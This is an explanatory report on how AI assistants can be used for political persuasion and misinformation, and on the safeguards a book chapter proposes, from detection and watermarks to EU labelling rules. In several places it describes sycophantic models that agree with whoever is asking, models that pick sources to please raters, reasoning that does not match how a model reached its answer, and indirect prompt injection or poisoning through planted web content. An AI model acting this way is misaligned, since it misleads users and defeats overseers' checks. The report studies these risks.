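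All the questions were in English. NPR also describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when researchers asked in Chinese than when they asked in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. Two people could therefore ask the same assistant the same question in different languages and get different pictures of a government, even without personalisation.

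### Can an assistant win an argument about politics?

Chapter 16's fourth risk is that propagandists will use assistants to manipulate opinion. According to the chapter, privacy and personal tailoring would help them, as would repetition, because repetition makes a false claim more believable and harder to correct.

Recent trials support the general worry more than the emphasis on tailoring. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. A model's persuasiveness depended mainly on its instructions and its post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from text. The model's size and its use of personal information mattered less,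 according to Beckwith's *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*. Even small models that anyone can download could persuade people effectively.

Argyle (2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not much more persuasive than a single generic one. Conversation added little in Argyle's experiments, but the University of Oxford reported that it made models significantly more persuasive than fixed messages in the larger trial. Neither result is strong evidence about an assistant that someone has used for a year, because a model in a trial has far less information about the person.

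Hackenburg and colleagues also found a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. This makes the chapter's distinction between misinformation and disinformation harder to apply, because a campaign that asks for the most convincing assistant, with no wish to deceive anyone, may get one that makes more false claims.

How far a chatbot shifts opinion depends on the subject. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a trial with more than 2,000 people during the 2024 US presidential race, in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. On a ballot measure, where party loyalty counts for less, support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion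 Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven leading models with standard campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements, with Claude the most persuasive and Grok the least. There is little evidence that online political advertisements change votes, so they are a fairly low standard of comparison.

### From a trial to an election

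Most of the people whose ratings shifted would still have voted as before, so a shift of 3.9 points on a rating scale does not mean a 3.9% swing in the vote. A propagandist also has to find an audience, which a trial provides.

By a rough calculation, chatbots could change eight votes in 10,000, even on assumptions that favor the propagandist. The calculation assumes that every chatbot used by the 4% of people who had recently sought election information from one pushed for the same candidate, and that this changed the vote of one user in 50 (4% × 2% = 0.08% of the electorate). Rival campaigns with their own chatbots would cancel out some of the effect. A shift of that size can decide a very close race, but it would not transform a country's politics.

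The doubts that Altay and other scholars have raised about the prevalence of misinformation also apply to AI. Falsehoods were already plentiful and easy to produce, so their influence depends on how many people want them and how many see them, and producing more does little to raise either number. Propagandists also had little need for AI. In an example from the chapter, an American industry group generated millions of comments to a regulator in 2017 under fake or stolen identities. According to Lawfare, several analyses after the 2024 US election judged fears of a wave of AI misinformation largely overblown, since falsehoods still came from crude video edits, memes and altered headlines.

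Overstating the threat also does harm. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* points out that Kremlin campaigns exaggerate their own influence, partly to justify their budgets, and that alarm about disinformation can lower trust in reliable media.

The argument from demand is convincing for social media feeds, where people who follow dubious sources have mostly chosen to, but it is weaker for assistants. The voter who asked about affordability in Michigan wanted ordinary information, yet the supply of websites determined the answer. Documented influence operations increasingly exploit this. The scenarios in Chapter 16 mostly involve assistants that propagandists have compromised or programmed, but in recent cases propagandists planted material where ordinary assistants would find it. NewsGuard found Copilot citing AmigoNews.net for the false claim that eight million people had signed a petition to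 impeach Taiwan's president. The site is part of a network of 13 fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls.

On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from the video, which had links to Russia. People who might doubt an anonymous video may believe the same accusation from an assistant because they trust its answers on other subjects.

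Such operations still have limited reach. A chatbot passes on a planted falsehood only if someone asks a specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards fail. Thousands of journalists cover a national election, so few subjects stay uncovered for long. But a state legislative primary may have no reporter covering it, and a few dozen votes can decide it.

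## The proposed safeguards and how well they work

Marchal and colleagues end Chapter 16 with seven safeguards. Developers could build four of them into their products: limits on what assistants do, detection of synthetic media, less personalisation, and more emphasis on facts. The other three are policies: restrictions on political and malicious use, transparency rules, and public education. They offer all seven as options and acknowledge a weakness or an open question in each.

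### Limits on what an assistant will do

To reduce slanted answers, developers could filter an assistant's inputs and outputs so that it never expresses a political opinion. They could also restrict what the assistant learns from outside material, so that propagandists cannot feed it falsehoods. According to DeepMind's report, such limits should work in the short term. But powerful models can develop abilities and pursue goals that nobody specified in training, so developers would have to keep monitoring them.

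A more immediate weakness of a ban on opinions is that it doesn't restrict which facts an assistant presents. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes. When NPR asked about affordability in Michigan, ChatGPT put one candidate first without stating an opinion.

Cutting off outside material also has a drawback, because an assistant that cannot read the web cannot report yesterday's court ruling. Web access, however, exposes it to false or malicious content. Marchal and colleagues (2026) describe models as still highly susceptible to poisoned data and to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page that the model retrieves.

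Assistants have become less restricted, at least on news. They refused far fewer questions in the BBC's later round of tests than in its first.

### Detecting synthetic media

Detection is meant to protect shared knowledge from pollution by helping people identify AI-generated material. A classifier uses the style of a text or image to predict whether AI produced it. The chapter's example is an OpenAI classifier that caught 26% of AI-written English texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones.

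Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are AI-written. The classifier would flag 26 of them, along with 81 of the 900 human-written texts (9%). Only 26 of its 107 flags (about 24%) would be correct, so an editor who treated each flag as proof would usually accuse a human writer wrongly. The classifier would also miss 74 of the AI-written texts.

The share of correct flags depends on how common AI text is. If half of the 1,000 texts were AI-written, the classifier would flag 130 correctly and 45 wrongly, so 74% of its flags would be right. A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only when AI text makes up more than about 26% of the total. OpenAI withdrew the classifier in July 2023 because its accuracy was low.

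A watermark is a hidden pattern that the developer's own model adds, so a detector can look for that pattern instead of guessing from style. In a simplified version for text, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half, and the model slightly favours one half, drawing 60% of its words from it. A watermarked 25-word post would then have about 15 words from the favoured half, where chance would give 12.5 on average with a standard deviation of 2.5, so plenty of human posts would score as high. A 400-word article would have about 240, against an expected 200 with a standard deviation of 10, which almost never happens by chance. Short posts are therefore hard to check, and they are a large part of what people share.

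*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* acknowledges that attackers can defeat both methods and that text detectors do poorly on short texts and in languages other than English. Developers also have little control over how people use open-source models.

Two current safeguards are SynthID, Google's watermarking tool, and C2PA, a standard for signed records of where content came from. Marchal and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that C2PA was gaining support but remained "far from ubiquitous". Partial coverage creates a new problem, since a politician could dismiss a witness's genuine video because it lacks a record. Marchal and colleagues also regard SynthID as necessary but insufficient. It mainly indicates whether AI generated something, which is a poor guide to whether it is true. A real photograph with a false caption misleads people without any AI, while someone may use AI only to remove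 a distracting background.

### Less personalisation and more reflection

To keep assistants from entrenching their users' views, developers could personalise answers less and add prompts that make people stop and think. Facebook took a similar step in 2020, when it restricted some personalised recommendations to address polarisation, and the news service Ground News encourages readers to vary their sources. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which such advice and short information-literacy videos helped people recognise emotional manipulation and share more carefully.

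*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* adds that an assistant would have to be open about prompting people to read opposing sources. If it quietly steers someone towards opposing newspapers, it influences their beliefs without their knowledge, even if the newspapers are good. If it explains why it is suggesting another source, the person is free to refuse.

Reducing personalisation may achieve little by itself, because a user can reveal the answer they hope for in a single question. In the number puzzle, default GPT-5.1 reinforced people's guesses without a long record of their views. In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, personal information also affected persuasion less than the model's instructions and post-training did.

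The report also proposes testing models for political bias and recruiting more varied human raters. Such tests exist, including Forum AI's comparison of four chatbots, and they can reveal a fixed slant. Varied raters could help remove that slant, but they would not necessarily prevent sycophancy. If left-wing and right-wing raters each reward answers that agree with them, a model can satisfy both groups by agreeing with whoever is asking. To catch this, a tester has to ask the same question several times while posing as users with different politics.

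One part of HumanAgencyBench offers some evidence on whether assistants encourage people to think. Sturgeon and colleagues had simulated users, typically students, ask 25 models for guidance and request that they not give the answer. The models scored 33.5% on average, and a typical response gave a detailed explanation and then stated the answer anyway. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 62%, and OpenAI's best performer, GPT-5, scored 43%. These percentages are average marks on a scoring guide, not the share of responses that were good. They suggest that in 2025 many models were poor at holding back an answer even when a user asked them to.

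### Citing sources and admitting gaps

Making assistants more factual is the most direct way to protect users who accept false answers. Marchal and colleagues want assistants to cite a source for each factual claim, judge how trustworthy sources are, and warn users when little reliable information exists. They also want developers to train models on varied, regularly updated data and invest in fact-checking tools.

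A citation helps only if the source supports the claim, and in the broadcasters' test of news answers, it often did not. The presence of links is therefore a bad measure of success.

A footnote in Chapter 16 raises the harder problem that an advanced model might choose the sources it expects people to find persuasive. Ordinary training could produce this behaviour without anyone intending it. If raters give higher marks to answers that look well supported, a model can earn those marks by finding the best evidence and following it, or by settling on an answer and then finding an impressive source that agrees. A rater with two minutes per answer may be unable to tell the difference, so training rewards both.

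A test that compares each claim with its citation can pass a misleading answer. For example, a model asked whether a food supplement improves memory might cite a small university trial that found a benefit and leave out three larger trials that found none. The answer would pass because the link works and the paper supports the claim. To catch the omission, a tester would have to search for the evidence independently and compare it with what the model chose. Marchal and colleagues observe that current evaluations still focus on whether claims trace back to sources, and they want agents to assess the reliability of those sources as well.

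In the Artificial Analysis tests, some leading models rarely guessed when they lacked an answer, while others often did. A model can therefore learn to decline such questions, but this is harder in a data void, where it finds an answer and has to detect that the two websites behind it are untrustworthy.

Assistants also have to correct users' mistakes. Sturgeon and colleagues recorded an average score of 39.6% on the HumanAgencyBench test of whether assistants do this unprompted. Models from xAI, the maker of Grok, scored highest, at 50.6%. The typical response neither repeated the falsehood nor pointed it out, and a user could easily take that silence for agreement.

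### Restricting political and malicious use

Companies could use licences and terms of service to ban campaigning, lobbying or persuading voters with their assistants, which would make influence operations harder to run. Marchal and colleagues explain that scholars have objected to similar bans on political advertising because such bans tend to favour incumbents, who already have ample resources. A first-time candidate who lacks a sitting senator's press office and well-known name gains more from an assistant that drafts leaflets, and so loses more from a ban.

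Developers differ in which political uses they prohibit. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic had banned all lobbying and campaign content, but in September 2025 it narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. The narrower rule better addresses the objection about incumbents, though it requires the company to judge what counts as deceptive.

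Enforcement is difficult in either case. According to the report, it depends on knowing who is responsible, which becomes less clear when an assistant decides for itself how to pursue a goal. Terms of service are also hard to enforce against someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that even small models of this kind could persuade people effectively. The terms also don't stop a propagandist who publishes false articles for other people's assistants to find, since that person never needs an account. Better source checking is likely to do more against this method than a ban.

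### Labels and disclosure

Marchal and colleagues suggest that governments could require labels on AI-generated content and make bots identify themselves, or ban bots from impersonating people. They mention a 2019 California law on bots, which critics faulted for weak enforcement. The European Union has since gone further.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) summarises these duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act and has been in force since July 27, 2026, gave some providers four extra months to start marking content.

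| Duty | Who must comply | In effect since |
|---|---|---|
| Design systems to tell people that they are dealing with an AI | Providers | August 2, 2026 |
| Add machine-readable marks to AI-generated or manipulated content | Providers | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026 for systems on the market before August 2 |
| Disclose deepfakes | Deployers | August 2, 2026 |
| Disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest that had no human review or editorial control | Deployers | August 2, 2026 |

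All four duties therefore apply as of December 2026. Deployers must also tell people when they are exposed to systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits. According to *You Talkin' to Me*, a guide by the law firm Ropes & Gray, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission finalised in June.

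Article 50 exempts corrections to spelling and grammar, as well as public-interest text that a person has reviewed. The second exemption makes sense for a newspaper whose editor checks AI-assisted articles, but a propagandist with an editor could try to use it too. The machine-readable marks help readers only if a website or browser detects them and displays a notice. Article 50 does not cover the chapter's other transparency proposals, under which companies would publish the demographic make-up of their raters, explain how they test for ideological bias, and report harms in a public database.

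A label that shows where content came from doesn't show whether it is true, and a reader who takes "AI-generated" to mean "false" will reject accurate articles. Labels that rate truth directly have a different problem, which Lu, Wang and colleagues examined in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) by reanalysing an earlier experiment. In each of 480 sequences, 11 people judged in turn whether a news item was real or fake, and each could see the earlier verdicts. In two-thirds of the sequences, they also saw an AI's verdict. The AI was right 75% of the time, compared with about 51.5% for people's unaided impressions.

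A standard way to compare such signals is by their log-odds:

weight of a signal = ln(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

The AI's verdict has a weight of ln(0.75 ÷ 0.25) = 1.10, and one person's impression has a weight of about 0.06. A perfectly rational participant would therefore count the AI's verdict as worth about 18 personal impressions and follow it every time. The average participant gave it about half the weight of their own impression. But they gave it about 3.5 times the weight of an earlier participant's verdict, and about six times if they saw the AI's verdict before forming an impression. The groups' accuracy was around 54% without the AI and fell well below 50% when the AI was wrong.

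Lu and colleagues also show how such labels can make agreement misleading. If a thousand people follow the same AI, their matching verdicts look like independent judgements but contain no more evidence than the AI's single verdict.

In one model, people are right 70% of the time on their own. If they treat the AI as weak evidence, the group settles on the truth in 89% of cases where the AI is right and 62% of cases where it is wrong. If they follow the AI, those figures become 100% and 0%. Following it gives better results overall only if it is right more than about 84.5% of the time. In simulations, showing different users verdicts from different AI systems helped keep the group's judgment informative, because the systems were less likely to make the same errors.

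### Teaching people to check

Public education is meant to make users less likely to accept false answers. Marchal and colleagues want programmes to teach critical thinking, fact-checking, and ways of prompting assistants for well-supported answers. They think this is more useful than telling people that AI can spread disinformation. A general warning could do harm if it makes people doubt true claims as well as false ones.

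DeepMind's report finds compelling evidence that digital literacy programmes work in certain circumstances. It expresses less confidence that "pre-bunking", or preparing people for a falsehood in advance, would work when the falsehood comes from a personalised assistant, and it calls for more research. A video can teach people to notice an angry, manipulative post, but an assistant's mistake may be harder to notice because the tone may be calm and helpful.

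In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback helped participants discount a bad adviser, but suspicion alone did not protect many of them. This suggests a promising lesson in which learners ask an assistant difficult questions and then see the correct answers.

Marchal and colleagues want AI literacy to become a core civic skill, on a par with reading. Governments have so far required little. The European Union's AI Act originally required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since the July amendment, companies have only had to take measures that support AI literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. Even the original duty covered people who operate AI systems for a company, so it did not directly help voters at home.

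### Agents that others can check

In their 2026 paper, Marchal and colleagues go beyond the seven safeguards because they anticipate agents that gather information from one another with little human involvement. They want each agent to make claims that someone could prove wrong, a property they call falsifiability. On request, an agent would list its evidence and tools, explain how it vetted its sources and weighed conflicting ones, and state what would make its conclusion fail.

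If a user asked what identification a voter needs, such an agent might cite the state election office, mention that an older news article contradicts it, and add that the answer would be wrong if a court had suspended the law. The user could then check for a court ruling.

Models cannot yet reliably explain how they reached an answer. The report acknowledges that a model's written reasoning is often a plausible account that doesn't match how it reached its answer. Researchers are trying to trace the actual computation inside models, but their methods may not scale to the largest ones. The report also cites research in which people either ignored complex explanations or trusted a system more simply because it gave one, so an audit trail could make users more likely to accept a wrong answer. As a partial remedy, the report suggests short answers that let users open the evidence behind a claim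 when they want it.

They also propose verifiable credentials, which are cryptographically secured identity markers that record details such as an agent's owner, model version and main training data. Together with provenance chains, which are signed records of how content was made, these could show who made something, with what technology and on whose authority. This would help against false consensus. If agents turn one invented story into ten articles, a reader who can trace all ten to the same origin knows to count them as one source.

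But a signature does not make a claim true, since a propagandist can sign a lie. The records could also expose a whistleblower or help a government track its critics, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* acknowledges that such metadata creates a risk of surveillance. The system also needs wide adoption. If a major developer stays out, unsigned content will remain common and a missing signature will reveal little.

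To keep errors from circulating between AI systems, the paper proposes "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of human-vetted scientific, historical and cultural knowledge. Libraries, universities and heritage organisations would maintain them as a reference for checking claims. They would suit settled subjects such as the boiling point of water or the date of a treaty. They would help less with next month's state legislative primary, where fresh reporting is lacking, though the paper also calls for investment in journalists and editors. Someone would have to decide what belongs in the collections, and standards of evidence differ between cultures. The paper recommends that experts, educators and communities help set such standards, instead of leaving them to AI companies.

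The hardest problem to solve through engineering is the conflict between what a user wants and what serves shared knowledge. The report gives the example of a person who sincerely wants to explore the theory that the Earth is flat. A full, non-judgmental account satisfies their curiosity but may lend the theory credibility, while constant corrections may seem pedantic. The report suggests a fixed minimum standard for all agents, such as refusing to incite violence or create a clear public health risk. Above that minimum, an agent would add context by default and leave the user in control.

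The report also suggests a marketplace in which people choose among assistants with different approaches to knowledge, supported by clear labels, auditable standards and independent tests. Without these measures, the market could easily reward flattery, because users tend to like sycophantic chatbots and companies that profit from keeping users have a reason to supply them.
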